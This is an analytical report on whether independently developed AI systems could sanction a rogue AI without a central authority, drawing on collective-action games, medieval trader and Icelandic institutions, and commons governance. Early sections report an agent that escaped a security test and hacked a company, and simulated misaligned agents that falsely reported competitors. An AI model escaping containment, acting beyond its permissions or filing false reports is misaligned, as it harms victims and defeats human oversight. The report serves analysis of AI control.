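# Can many independently developed AI systems police a rogue system without a central authority?

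## What policing without a central authority requires

People often punish wrongdoers without a state. Traders stop dealing with a cheat, and network operators block a machine that sends out spam. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) calls enforcement decentralized when penalties result from the separate decisions of ordinary agents rather than from officials such as police or judges. This report uses "decentralized sanctioning" in the same sense, where a sanction is any penalty that others impose on a rule-breaker, such as exclusion, a fine, loss of access or even destruction. The popular claim that good AI will stop bad AI assumes that many AI systems from different developers could sanction one of their number with nobody in charge.

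Suppose a company runs an AI system to manage its accounts, and the system starts copying itself onto rented servers and stealing passwords to pay the rent. It will run into many other AI systems. The server firm's system could close its account, a bank's payment-screening system could refuse its payments, and the systems guarding the networks it is trying to enter could block its traffic and warn each other. None of these systems can give the others orders, and each loses something by getting involved, such as a paying customer or time spent fending off a counterattack.

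### Agents, rogue systems and authority

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes AI agents as goal-directed systems that can act on their own, typically large language models that use scripts and other programs. According to the survey, a group of such agents has no natural central point of control.

A rogue system is an AI system, or a group of its copies, that causes serious harm outside what its owner or the law permits. The cause can be misalignment, where the system pursues something its developer and owner did not intend, or misuse, where a person directs it to do harm. The system need not be rebelling. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a security test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward objected to calling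 the agent rogue, telling Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that it had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. His point about motive is fair, but the definition used here still covers the case because it depends on harm and permission.

Independent development means that different developers train their own models and make their own decisions about them. Having different owners is not enough, because a thousand companies can each run their own agent on the same underlying model, and a trick that fools one agent may then fool them all. Experiments often don't separate independent development from separate ownership. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) is about agents that different parties deploy, but in its main runs the well-behaved and badly behaved agents are versions of one language model.

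A central authority is one body that can both decide who has broken a rule and compel the others to obey its decision. Many real arrangements have only one of these powers.

### Three arrangements that people confuse

With no central authority at all, each member finds out about the offence, judges it and responds on its own. For example, a network operator might block any traffic it considers hostile without asking anyone.

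A group can also have a shared judge and private enforcement. The judge declares who broke the rule but cannot compel anyone to act, so any sanction must come from the members. *The Role Of Institutions In The Revival Of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) analysed the medieval Champagne fairs in these terms. Reputation can keep traders honest if everyone knows how everyone else has behaved. That is impractical in a large community, but private judges can make reputation work with far less information. The historical example is shaky, because *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie) re-examined the fairs and found that public institutions enforced the contracts. The theoretical point still holds, but the fairs are poor evidence that such a system ever existed.

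Some proposals for AI have the same structure. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent that observes a breach reports it. Once the breach is verified, each party that deals with the offender proportionately reduces its dealings, then restores them after the offender has made amends. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) draws on medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender and left the punishment to private parties.

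The reverse arrangement is shared detection with a central penalty, where members watch and report and one body punishes. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulation, marketing agents report each other's deceptive posts to a social media platform, which removes offenders. A good result there is weak evidence about policing without a centre, because the platform can remove anyone and the agents never have to overpower anybody. The simulation is better evidence about the quality of reports, because Ye and Steinhardt found that misaligned agents falsely reported rule-abiding members to get rid of competitors.

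### The steps of a sanction

A sanction has to go through the same steps no matter who carries it out, and if any step fails, the offender goes unpunished.

Somebody must first detect the harm. Even the offender's own developer can be slow to do so. OpenAI's agent had been free for a week before the company noticed, according to a Reuters report that Moon (2026) summarised in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. Somebody must then establish who is responsible, which is called attribution. The victim of a password theft sees a login from a rented server. That leaves three separate questions: which system sent it, who owns that system and how many other copies are running. A wrong answer means punishing an innocent party.

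Next, enough members must agree that the act breaks a rule. Hadfield and Weingast model this step with two buyers who deal repeatedly with one seller. Each buyer has a private way of judging whether a delivery was acceptable, which the other cannot reproduce. For example, the seller might charge 10, save 5 by delivering something worthless, and value next round's profit at 90% of today's. If one buyer stays away for a round, the seller loses 4.5, which is less than the 5 it saved. If both stay away, it loses 9. A boycott therefore deters the seller only when both buyers join, and both will join only if they see the same delivery as a wrong. Hadfield and Weingast propose a public system of classification, run by an institution that acts as a shared judge but need not have any power to enforce its findings.

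The members must then act, and their action must work on the particular offender. Sanctions can deter an offender by making further harm unattractive, or disable it by making further harm impossible. The difference may be large for AI systems. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions in a run and carried on regardless. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and it treated a report against it as more conflict. This is thin evidence because it comes from one agent in one simulation. But if sanctions do not deter a rogue system, the others have to take away its servers, money or access, and do this for most of its copies.

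Finally, the enforcers must withstand retaliation. Fear of retaliation weakens enforcement even if no one retaliates, because the likelihood of a counterattack tempts people to leave punishment to others, as *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) points out.

Whether a group can police a rogue system depends largely on three conditions. The first is detection, which means noticing the harm and tracing it to its source. The second is the coordination burden, which is the effort and resources members spend on agreeing, acting together and absorbing the counterattack. The third is the attacker's advantage, which is the degree to which causing harm takes fewer resources, less time or less effort than preventing or stopping it. A system that does its damage in an hour beats a group that needs a day to agree, however well the group would have fought. Strength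 in one condition does not make up very well for weakness in another. Even perfect detection is no help if no member will take on the burden of responding.

### The second-order free-rider problem

An ordinary free rider breaks the rule while benefiting from everyone else's restraint. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) describes a second-order free rider as one who keeps the rule but does not punish those who break it. Everyone gains when somebody stops the offender, but each would rather leave that burden to somebody else.

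An obvious response is to punish the shirkers as well. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* includes such a rule, under which agents that keep serving a sanctioned agent risk sanctions themselves. But punishing a shirker also burdens whoever does it, so members are tempted to leave that to others too, and the same problem recurs at each further level. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* adds that when everybody keeps the rule, nothing distinguishes members who would punish from members who would not, so the willingness to punish can decline unnoticed until someone breaks the rule. A defence against rogue AI systems would seem especially vulnerable to this if it rarely had to act.

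Groups can also pay into a common fund for punishment in advance, though this is a step towards a central authority. In the research the same paper reviews, this "pool punishment" keeps cooperation more stable than punishment by individual members, provided that those who fail to contribute are punished too.

#### When several must act together

Two small games illustrate the problem. In the first, ten agents face a rogue system. Each agent loses 5 unless at least four act against it, and acting lowers an agent's payoff by 2 whether or not enough others join in.

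If nobody acts, each agent loses 5. An agent that acted alone would lose 7, the same 5 plus 2 for acting to no effect, so no agent has a reason to act. Suppose instead that exactly four act. Each of the four loses 2 and the other six lose nothing. If one of the four stopped, it would lose 5 instead of 2, because three are not enough. If one of the six joined, it would lose 2 and change nothing else. Both situations are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. No other number is stable. When one, two or three act, each of them loses 2 without preventing the loss of 5, so each would do better to stop. When five or more act, any one of them could stop and avoid losing 2, because at least four would remain.

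The group loses 50 in the bad outcome and 8 in the good one. Even the four agents that act are better off than if nobody had, but ten sensible agents can stay in the bad outcome indefinitely. An agent gains from acting only when exactly three others act, so risking 2 to save 5 is worthwhile only if it thinks the chance of that is above 40%. If the other nine decide independently, each with the same probability of acting, the chance that exactly three act is at most about 27%. Identical agents with no way of settling which four should act therefore have no reason to act. There are 210 ways to pick four agents out of ten, and the six left out always do best.

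#### When one is enough

Diekmann (1985) showed in *Volunteer's Dilemma* that the trouble remains even if a single agent can do the job. If the losses stay the same but one actor is enough, "nobody acts" is no longer stable, because an agent that expected all the others to do nothing would rather lose 2 by acting than lose 5. But each agent would still prefer that another acted.

If nothing marks out one agent as the volunteer, the natural solution to consider is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which every agent acts with the same probability and none can gain by changing it. For agents to randomise like this, acting and sitting still must carry the same expected loss. An agent loses 2 by acting, and loses 5 by sitting still if all the others sit still too, so the chance that all the others sit still must be 2/5. If each of n agents sits still with probability q, then qⁿ⁻¹ = 2/5, and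 the chance that nobody acts is qⁿ = (2/5)^(n/(n−1)).

| Number of agents | Chance that a given agent acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 16% |
| 5 | 20% | 32% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% |
| 100 | 1% | 40% |

Adding potential enforcers does not necessarily increase enforcement. Each new agent gives the others another reason to wait, and in this equilibrium that slightly outweighs the chance that the new agent will act. Sharing the burden also doesn't reduce what each agent loses. Each expects to lose 2, the same as if it always acted itself, so ten agents together expect to lose 20 over a problem that one of them could have solved at a loss of 2.

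#### What the games leave out

People do not follow the equilibrium very closely. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) reports an experiment in which 252 students played a game where one player could steal 50 units from each of the others, and any single victim could recover everybody's money at a personal cost of 25. As the number of victims rose from two to five, the share of victims who acted fell from 0.47 to 0.24. That was still well above the equilibrium rate of 0.16, and the thief got away no more often with five victims than with two. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reports a one-shot experiment with groups of 3 to about 100, in which individual volunteering did not fall steadily with group size. There is therefore fairly good evidence that individuals are tempted to wait, but the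 equilibrium prediction that larger groups fail more often does not hold reliably for people. Experiments on human students are not much of a guide to whether it holds for AI agents.

The costs in both games are also fixed. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost of volunteering falls as more volunteers come forward, and if the initial cost is low enough, a larger group can be more likely to produce a volunteer. The same might be true of defenders who share what they learn about an attacker.

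Repeating the game changes the incentives more deeply. Each game above is played once, but in Hadfield and Weingast's model two buyers deal with the same seller repeatedly. If one buyer fails to join a justified boycott, the other concludes that boycotts no longer work and stops joining them, which leaves the seller free to cheat both. Each buyer therefore has a reason to join now, to keep the threat of future boycotts credible. Reputation can have a similar effect where partners change, if others learn who helped and who did not. Both effects depend on the participants expecting to interact again, and a rogue system that can do lasting damage in one attack may leave them little chance to do so.

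The games also assume that all the agents are identical, although in practice their enforcement costs would differ. Przepiorka and Diekmann ran a second version in which punishing the thief cost one victim 25 and the others 35. The players came to leave the job to the victim with the lowest cost, who in the last five rounds acted 90% of the time with two victims and 84% with five. Thieves went unpunished less often than in groups with equal costs. The players did this without appointing a leader; they only had to see whose cost was lowest. In the case of the password thief, that would probably be the firm renting out the servers, which can close the account and lose only one customer. Przepiorka and Diekmann conjecture that if the job took four enforcers, groups would settle on the four strongest in the same way, but their experiment did not test this.

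## Shunning and outlawry: the Maghribi traders and medieval Iceland

Two medieval societies are the usual real-world evidence that repeated dealing and reputation can keep wrongdoers in check. In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants around the Mediterranean refused to employ agents who had cheated a fellow merchant. From about 930 to 1262, Iceland had laws and courts but no king, army or police to enforce verdicts. Both societies relied on exclusion, which means refusing to deal with the offender, although an Icelandic outlaw could also be killed. Historians still disagree about how much of this control came from private sanctions, especially among the traders.

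### Greif's model of the traders

The Maghribi traders came from the Muslim West (North Africa west of Egypt, Sicily and Spain). A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could save himself a voyage by asking a trader in Palermo to sell his goods there. The merchant could not watch the sale, so his agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Most of what historians know about these arrangements comes from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom where people left discarded papers that might contain the name of God.

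Greif (1993) argues in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the traders dealt with this problem largely without help from the state, an idea he first put forward in 1989. Merchants hired their agents from within the group, shared news about them in business letters, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated another member. A cheat also lost protection when he sent out goods of his own, because an agent who stole them did not count as a cheat.

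The threat works if an agent has more to lose from dismissal than he can gain by theft. Suppose he can steal goods worth 50 but forfeits that period's wage if he does, and he values each period's income at 90% of the previous period's. If he stays honest and earns a wage of w every period, his income is worth w + 0.9w + 0.81w and so on, or 10w in total. If he steals and nobody ever hires him again, he has 50. A wage of 5 is therefore just enough to keep him honest.

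Suppose a thief has a chance p of finding another job next period on the same terms, and never works again if he fails. Stealing is then worth 50 plus 0.9 × p × 10w, so w must be at least 50/(10 − 9p) to deter theft. At p = 80%, the wage has to be about 18. If the thief could try again every period, with the same 80% chance each time, the wage would have to be 41. The boycott doesn't need to be complete, since a wage of about 9 is enough at p = 50%. The required wage rises steeply only when a thief is more likely than not to find work.

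Slow news does similar harm. If an agent can rob k employers in a row before the news spreads, the wage has to be 50 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ), which is 9.5 for two thefts and 20.5 for five.

*The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) explains why a merchant who had lost nothing would still turn away a capable agent who had cheated someone else. He does so because he expects other merchants to shun the agent too. Suppose that in each period there is a 20% chance that a merchant and his agent part for an unrelated reason, such as a bankruptcy. An agent with a good name then finds another employer at once, but a known cheat does not if everyone else shuns him. At a wage of w, the job is therefore worth only w/0.28, or about 3.6w, to the cheat, instead of 10w. Keeping him honest takes a wage of 14, so a merchant who hires someone else at 5 saves 9 a period. He would do this even if he cared nothing about punishing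 cheats.

Shunning avoids the second-order free-rider problem because a merchant benefits from shunning a cheat. But this works only if merchants expect one another to do the same. If they expect others to go on hiring the cheat, he is no more expensive to employ than anyone else, and they have no reason to avoid him. Greif thinks the merchants of Genoa did expect others to go on hiring cheats, and so relied more on courts and on the threat that a merchant would stop hiring an agent who had cheated him.

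### The dispute over the letters

Edwards and Ogilvie, who also questioned the standard history of the Champagne fairs, reject most of this. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), they reread the five cases they considered Greif's only direct evidence and concluded that none showed a group-wide boycott.

Both sides write most about the case of Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem. In a letter of 1055 he complained that people could not discuss anything without bringing up the money he had supposedly taken from a Maghribi gentleman. Greif had written that merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with him. Edwards and Ogilvie printed the letter and found much less in it. It does not identify the victim as a trader, and it mentions debts to the authorities. The rumours had reached people in Jerusalem, Alexandria and probably Fustat, all within 315 miles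 of each other. Only one merchant had stopped answering Abun's letters, and he was doing business with Abun again within four years.

Greif replied that a translation had misled Edwards and Ogilvie into inferring that Abun faced charges in court, and that the original word means a hall where people gathered. He also pointed to another letter, in which Abun wrote that nobody in those lands would become his partner. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whose work on these merchants both sides cite, had concluded that Abun cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his circle of associates. If so, the case supports Greif's view that the sanction was strong. It would also show that a false report can do lasting harm, since the exclusion outlasted the accusation.

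The other main disagreement is about courts. Edwards and Ogilvie describe traders who registered partnerships by deed, sued each other before Jewish judges and sometimes went on to the Muslim authorities, who could send soldiers to collect a debt. Greif never denied that the traders used courts, but he objects that the examples include at most four disputes over agency between Maghribi traders, all of them in Jewish courts. Those courts had few penalties of their own and struggled to reach an agent who had moved away. In 1085, one trader went to court over a partnership formed about ten years earlier, after his partner had avoided him the whole time.

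Counting lawsuits does not settle much, however, as Greif himself acknowledges, because lawsuits may be rare either when a court is useless or when it is so effective that nobody dares to cheat. In the published version of their critique (2012), Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts. They still deny that there was an exclusive coalition and insist that the traders used the law to enforce agency agreements.

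Greif's indirect evidence seems stronger to me than the five disputed cases.

About 15% of the content of the traders' letters concerns other traders' behaviour, whereas a study of thousands of letters from sixteenth-century Genoa found none that broadcast the details of a deal to outsiders. Greif also counts 71% of the Maghribi traders as both merchants and agents, compared with 21% in mid-twelfth-century Genoa. His model predicts this, because an agent with goods of his own in other people's hands has more to lose. The traders also rarely dealt with outsiders. Greif counts between six and ten Muslim agents and partners in the many examples Edwards and Ogilvie give, compared with at least 550 Maghribi ones.

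Most specialists on the letters take a view between these two positions. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, found that the business community did use reputation as a group, but not in the way Greif proposed. Goldberg (2012) describes merchants who used both gossip and legal mechanisms. The traders therefore seem to be a case of exclusion with a weak court also available, so they are poor evidence for exclusion with no court at all.

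### Slow news, false reports and people who leave

News travelled slowly. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died, and Edwards and Ogilvie doubt that a group with such poor communications could have punished anyone together. Greif answers that the whole group did not have to know about every theft, as long as a merchant could make enquiries before hiring. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, suggests how this could have worked. Drawing on more than 200 letters, she describes clusters of traders who knew each other well, with fewer ties between the clusters. Information collects within each cluster and crosses to another along those ties, which takes much less communication than keeping everybody informed of everything. Her account shows how such a network might have supported the trade without a small, close-knit group.

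False reports are harder to deal with. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that if a cheat can return by compensating his victim, a merchant can profit by inventing a theft. The letters contain many disputed accusations, including one plot by competitors to turn a trader's correspondent against him. Accusers also had reputations, which gave some protection. When a merchant in Fustat accused the Tunisian trader Yahya ben Musa of malpractice in about 1040, people who owed Yahya money withheld it. The head of the North African Jewish community reassured him that his accuser had made such claims before and that people remembered it. Yahya still wanted a judge to clear him, because nothing else would stop the affair.

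Exclusion also does little to deter someone who is ready to leave. One trader sent his brother to Fustat with a large consignment, and the brother became an alchemist's pupil. Greif counts this among the cases where cheating was unusually tempting, because the brother saw his future in alchemy rather than trade. In the model, if a thief can earn b per period elsewhere, the wage that keeps him honest rises from 5 to 5 + 0.9b. If b is 20, that wage is 23.

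An AI system that could get what it needed from a single theft would be in much the same position as the alchemist's pupil. So would one that could return under a new name, which is why proposed blacklists for AI agents depend on lasting identities.

### Law without police in Iceland

Iceland's settlers founded a general assembly, the Althing, in about 930. Chieftains sat in its legislature and chose the judges of its courts. The chieftaincies, 36 at first and later 39, were private property that an owner could sell, lend or leave to his heirs. Every farmer had to follow a chieftain but could choose which one, and could switch. The assembly's one paid official, the lawspeaker, recited a third of the law each summer, so anyone who attended for three years would hear all of it.

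Iceland's courts could give a verdict but had nobody to carry it out. A victim had to summon the offender, argue the case and collect what the court awarded. An offender who refused to pay could become an outlaw. A full outlaw lost his property, anybody could kill him without owing compensation, and anyone who sheltered him committed an offence. Lesser outlawry meant three years abroad. *Discipline or Punish?* (2020) describes outlawry as the harshest punishment possible in a society without a death penalty.

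Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, use Iceland to argue that law does not need police. They define outcasting as denying a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation and membership. As a modern example of coercion without physical force, they cite Richard Nixon, who handed over the Watergate tapes because refusing would have brought impeachment and disgrace. Icelandic outlawry was harsher because it combined outcasting with permission to kill the outlaw. But in both cases the body that gave the judgment left it to others to punish defiance.

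An offender who fought back could make his position worse. Friedman (1979) explains in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* that every injury the offender inflicted on his opponents' supporters gave rise to another case against him. Each case he ignored brought in more enemies, so a man who could hold off one family might eventually face several together. This method of enforcement works only if the offender's own supporters do not increase in number as fast as his enemies do.

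#### Claims that a victim could transfer

A poor farmer had little chance of enforcing a verdict against a powerful neighbour, so Icelandic law let him sell or give his claim to someone stronger. Suppose a court would award 100, and the farmer has a 10% chance of collecting it alone. A chieftain has an 80% chance and would spend 20 trying. The claim is worth 10 to the farmer and 60 to the chieftain, so both gain from a sale at any price in between. The sale also raises the offender's expected penalty from 10 to 80.

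This is a good answer to the second-order free-rider problem because one person can profit from enforcement. It also gives the weak some protection without relying on the strong to be generous. But the chieftain keeps most of the value if no other buyer is nearby. He may also want land or political support in return, so rewarding the strong for enforcing the law can make them stronger.

One problem with the Icelandic evidence is that the surviving law codes and sagas are mostly from the thirteenth century or later, although many of the sagas describe events long before. Walgenbach (2021), in *Excommunication and Outlawry in the Legal World of Medieval Iceland*, also argues that the Church's rules on excommunication shaped outlawry as these texts present it. If she is right, outlawry owed something to an international hierarchy. Gogłoza, in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State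 Socio-Political Order*, accepts that law and enforcement were private in an important sense but criticises the modern anarchists who hold Iceland up as an example.

### Testing the theory of a shared judge

Hadfield and Weingast argue that private enforcers need one public source of judgments, and providing one may have been the assembly's purpose. In articles published in 2012 and 2013, they used the same idea to explain why legal rules tend to be public, clear, general and stable. Such rules let each enforcer predict what the others will do. A single institution must also be able to settle unclear cases, or each enforcer will settle them differently. Its judgments must protect each enforcer's interests often enough to make joining in worthwhile.

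Iceland fits the first part of the theory well. The lawspeaker recited one body of law in public, and the assembly announced who had become an outlaw. Even the traders fit to some extent. Greif says their courts helped define cheating and made it public, which is useful even if a court can't force anyone to pay.

The best test came in about the year 1000, when the single source of judgments was about to split. Iceland's Christians and pagans each declared that they would no longer live under the same law. According to *Íslendingabók*, a history that Ari Thorgilsson wrote in the early twelfth century, both sides let the lawspeaker Thorgeir decide. Thorgeir, who was himself a pagan, warned that dividing the law would destroy the peace, and then ruled that everyone should become Christian, with a few concessions to pagan custom. He had no soldiers, but both sides accepted the ruling, apparently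 because they valued having one law more than getting their own way. This is only one episode, told a century later by a Christian priest, but it is what the theory would predict.

A few years later the Icelanders set up another court to decide cases on which the existing courts had deadlocked. This also fits, since enforcers have nothing to coordinate on when a court cannot reach a decision.

The end of the commonwealth fits less well. In the thirteenth century, Icelanders still had a lawspeaker and a shared body of law, and they still knew what counted as an offence. But enforcement failed because some offenders had become too strong for those who might have acted against them. A shared judge lets enforcers agree on a target, but they must also be strong enough to defeat it.

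### How a few families took over

Since chieftaincies were property, families could collect them by purchase, marriage and inheritance. The tithe, a church tax that Iceland adopted in the 1090s, also gave chieftains who owned churches an income that did not depend on attracting followers. By the early thirteenth century about half a dozen families held most of the chieftaincies. In theory a farmer could still leave his chieftain, but this did little good if the same family owned all the chieftaincies nearby.

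Concentration also made verdicts harder to enforce. A chieftain who defies a verdict may have 38 rough equals against him, whereas one of six roughly equal families has at most five against it and needs only two allies to match the other three. The leading families fought each other for decades. The king of Norway recruited some of their heads as his men, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted his rule.

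Friedman is reluctant to treat this as proof that the system was bound to fail. He considers the concentration of wealth as one cause, along with foreign ideas about monarchy and Norwegian interference. He calculated that even during the final conflicts, the rate of killing was about the same as the United States murder rate in the 1970s. The commonwealth also lasted more than three centuries, longer than many states. These are reasonable points in favor of the system as a place to live, but they are less reassuring about its ability to restrain its strongest members, which it ultimately failed to do.

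### Whether enforcers can become a cartel

Tyler Cowen argued in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that private enforcement tends to undermine itself. He imagined a society where people buy protection from competing companies. Customers of different companies will quarrel, so the companies agree in advance to arbitration. A company outside these agreements has to fight over every dispute, so its protection is almost worthless.

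Cowen argues that the companies can use the same power against honest competitors. An ordinary cartel tends to break down because members secretly cut their prices and new firms enter the market. The protection companies could stop both by refusing to arbitrate with anyone who charged less than the agreed price. So companies that cooperate well enough to control outlaws can also collude to set prices and crush competitors, which would make their network much like a government.

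Greif's model gives this argument some support. Merchants in the model avoid a cheat because nobody else will hire him, whether or not the theft revealed anything about his character. The same reasoning would apply to any label that everyone expected others to shun, including "sold below our price". The letters contain a hint of this. Edwards and Ogilvie mention a trader called Hayyim ben Emmanuel, who had to deny a rumour that he was trespassing on other merchants' trading territory. According to the historian Moshe Gil, people at the time considered such trespassing a grave offence. Hayyim thought the rumour was meant to drive him out of the city.

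Friedman replied in *Law as a Private Good* (1994) that the companies would not need an industry-wide network. Each pair could sign its own arbitration agreement, because fighting is expensive for both, even when one charges less than everybody else. A company that joined a boycott of the cheaper firm would give up an easy way to settle its own customers' disputes, so it would rather leave the boycott to others. A price cartel therefore has a free-rider problem, while each company benefits directly from its own arbitration agreements. Friedman had accepted in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973) that two or three companies might conspire successfully, but he thought that thousands could not.

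The reply works well against a cartel of many companies that deal with each other in pairs. It works less well when an outlaw can only be stopped by several enforcers acting together, because they then need some of the joint organisation that Friedman's companies do without. Iceland's history does not settle the question, since its leading families fought each other instead of colluding. But Cowen and Friedman both give reasons to worry when there are few enforcers. If a handful of developers controlled most of the AI systems capable of stopping a rogue one, they would be more like the last Icelandic families than the original 36 chieftains.

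## Villages, herders and laboratory groups that punish their own members

Farmers who share a canal can watch each other from the next field, whereas a Maghribi merchant often had to judge an agent from old letters. The farmers therefore catch offenders sooner and can punish them more lightly. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) collected cases of communities that had managed shared pasture, forest or water for centuries without an outside official enforcing the rules day to day.

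### Watching the canals of Valencia

Near Valencia, Spain, eight main canals carry water from the Turia River to about 16,000 hectares of farmland, most of it in plots smaller than a hectare. Rain is scarce, and the farmers have shared the water under their own rules for at least 550 years. When the river is low, as it usually is, they take turns in a fixed order. Each farmer takes as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none, and then the next one opens his gate. Nobody knows exactly when his turn will come, and a farmer who isn't ready misses it.

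The next farmer in line therefore waits near the canal anyway. He can see whether the farmer ahead of him is wasting water, and that farmer can see whether he opens his gate early. Neither needs extra effort to keep watch. Both can also watch the ditch-riders, who are paid guards. The ditch-riders answer to a syndic, whom the farmers on each canal elect from among themselves. Every Thursday the syndics of seven canals meet as a water court outside the cathedral. Anyone can bring a complaint against a neighbour, a guard or a syndic, and the syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the judgment.

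The best figures come from Castellón, a similar system whose books of fines survive for 1443 and 1486. Officials imposed 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest. Only about 200 fines a year were for taking water illegally. Ostrom compares this with about 25,000 chances to steal, or about 25 for each of roughly 1,000 households, which gives a recorded theft rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the farmers passed up about 97% of their chances to steal.

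The rules allowed heavy fines, but the historian Thomas Glick found that the actual fines were "a few pennies at the most". The accuser kept a third of each fine and the syndic kept the rest. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year were recorded only once that year.

Ostrom explains why such small fines were enough using the idea of "quasi-voluntary compliance", which she borrows from Margaret Levi's work on taxation. Most farmers will obey the rules as long as they believe that most others do, and nobody wants to be the only one who waits his turn. A small fine does some damage to the offender's reputation. It also shows him that the guards catch people, which reassures him that his neighbours aren't getting away with theft either. A large fine on a normally honest man who stole water to save his crop would mostly cause resentment.

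The same reasoning gives a farmer a selfish motive to keep watch. He needs to know whether others are obeying the rules before he decides whether to keep obeying them, and he learns this by watching even if he catches nobody. This eases the second-order free-rider problem, because only the farmers who watch get this information.

But each canal has a small central authority, although the farmers elect it. The syndic can fine a farmer and decide who gets water in a drought, and the court's decisions are final. The offender is also unusually easy to punish, because the right to water belongs to the land, which he cannot take with him, and he will need the canal again in a couple of weeks. The huertas (the Spanish name for these irrigated areas) are good evidence that a group can make violations easy to detect, but weaker evidence that it can punish them without officials.

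### Monitors and graduated sanctions

Ostrom identified design principles that the long-lasting, successful communities she studied tended to share. One is monitoring, in which the people who check on users are either users themselves or accountable to them. Another is graduated sanctions, in which rule-breakers are likely to face penalties that depend on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence.

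Japanese villages that shared mountain land had many levels of punishment. A village detective who caught an occasional offender could demand cash and sake on the spot. The village also confiscated the illegal harvest, and the offender had to pay to recover his tools and horses. For the worst offences, the village could shun him completely or banish him. Enforcement could also take account of disagreement about the rule itself. In one village, a detective found thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles before the official opening day because they believed the headman had set it too late to save their vegetables. The detective fined them, but the fine took the form of a donation to the village school.

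Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles against 91 later studies and coded 77 separate cases. They recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully and which of the features it had. Many cases lacked information on a given feature, so the totals differ from feature to feature.

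| Feature | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors were present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors were users or answered to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Sanctions were graduated | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |

Whom the monitors answer to seems to matter a great deal, although nine failures is a small sample. In Nepal, the users of one forest hired, paid and supervised two guards. In another forest, the local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were beginning to take too much timber. The evidence for graduated sanctions is weaker, because over a third of the failures had them too.

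These are correlations, and the causation may be reversed. Agrawal and Chhatre (2006), whom Cox and colleagues cite, studied 95 community forests in India and found guards more often where the forest was in poor condition, apparently because villages hire guards after the forest has deteriorated. Some researchers also doubt that sanctions matter much where social ties are strong. Frances Cleaver described people in a district of Zimbabwe who would rather spend time negotiating over water than impose penalties.

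### What happens when experimenters add punishment

In a village that uses fines, people also have family ties, gossip and remember past behavior for a long time, so it is hard to tell what effect the fines have. Laboratory experiments can add these factors one at a time.

In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) gave each of eight players 25 tokens a round. The players could invest them in a safe private account or in a shared resource that paid less per token as the group put more in. Groups that could neither talk nor fine one another overused the resource and achieved 21% of the greatest possible gain from it. A single chance to talk raised this to 55%. Groups whose players could pay to fine one another but could not talk achieved 37%, or 9% after subtracting the fees and fines. Groups that talked and then chose to adopt fines reached 93%, or 90% after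 the same subtraction.

The last groups may have been more cooperative to start with, since they chose their system. Even so, the drop from 37% to 9% shows that players who could punish but had not agreed on what deserved punishment wasted most of what they gained.

Most later experiments use a public-goods game. In the standard version, four players get 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 tokens but the contributor gets back only 0.4. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32. If one keeps everything and the others contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24.

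In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) let players see each other's contributions and then pay to reduce each other's earnings. In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, more than 80% of players contributed everything in the last round. Without the option to punish, about half contributed nothing in that round.

Players who stay together might punish free riders to raise contributions in later rounds. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) removed that motive by ensuring that none of their 240 participants met the same person twice. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, so wiping out the free rider's extra 12 would cost the punisher four tokens, with no chance of earning them back in later rounds with the same person. Still, 84% of players punished somebody at least once, and about three-quarters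 of the punishments went from above-average contributors to below-average ones. Contributions rose here too. Many people seem willing to pay to punish a free rider even when they gain nothing by it, which the theory of the second-order free-rider problem does not predict.

#### When cooperators become the targets

Fehr and Gächter's students were in Zurich, but Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities, from Boston and Copenhagen to Muscat and Chengdu (*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, 2008). People in every city punished free riders. In some cities they also often punished players who had contributed at least as much as they had. The players stayed in the same groups for ten rounds, so some of this may have been revenge for earlier punishment.

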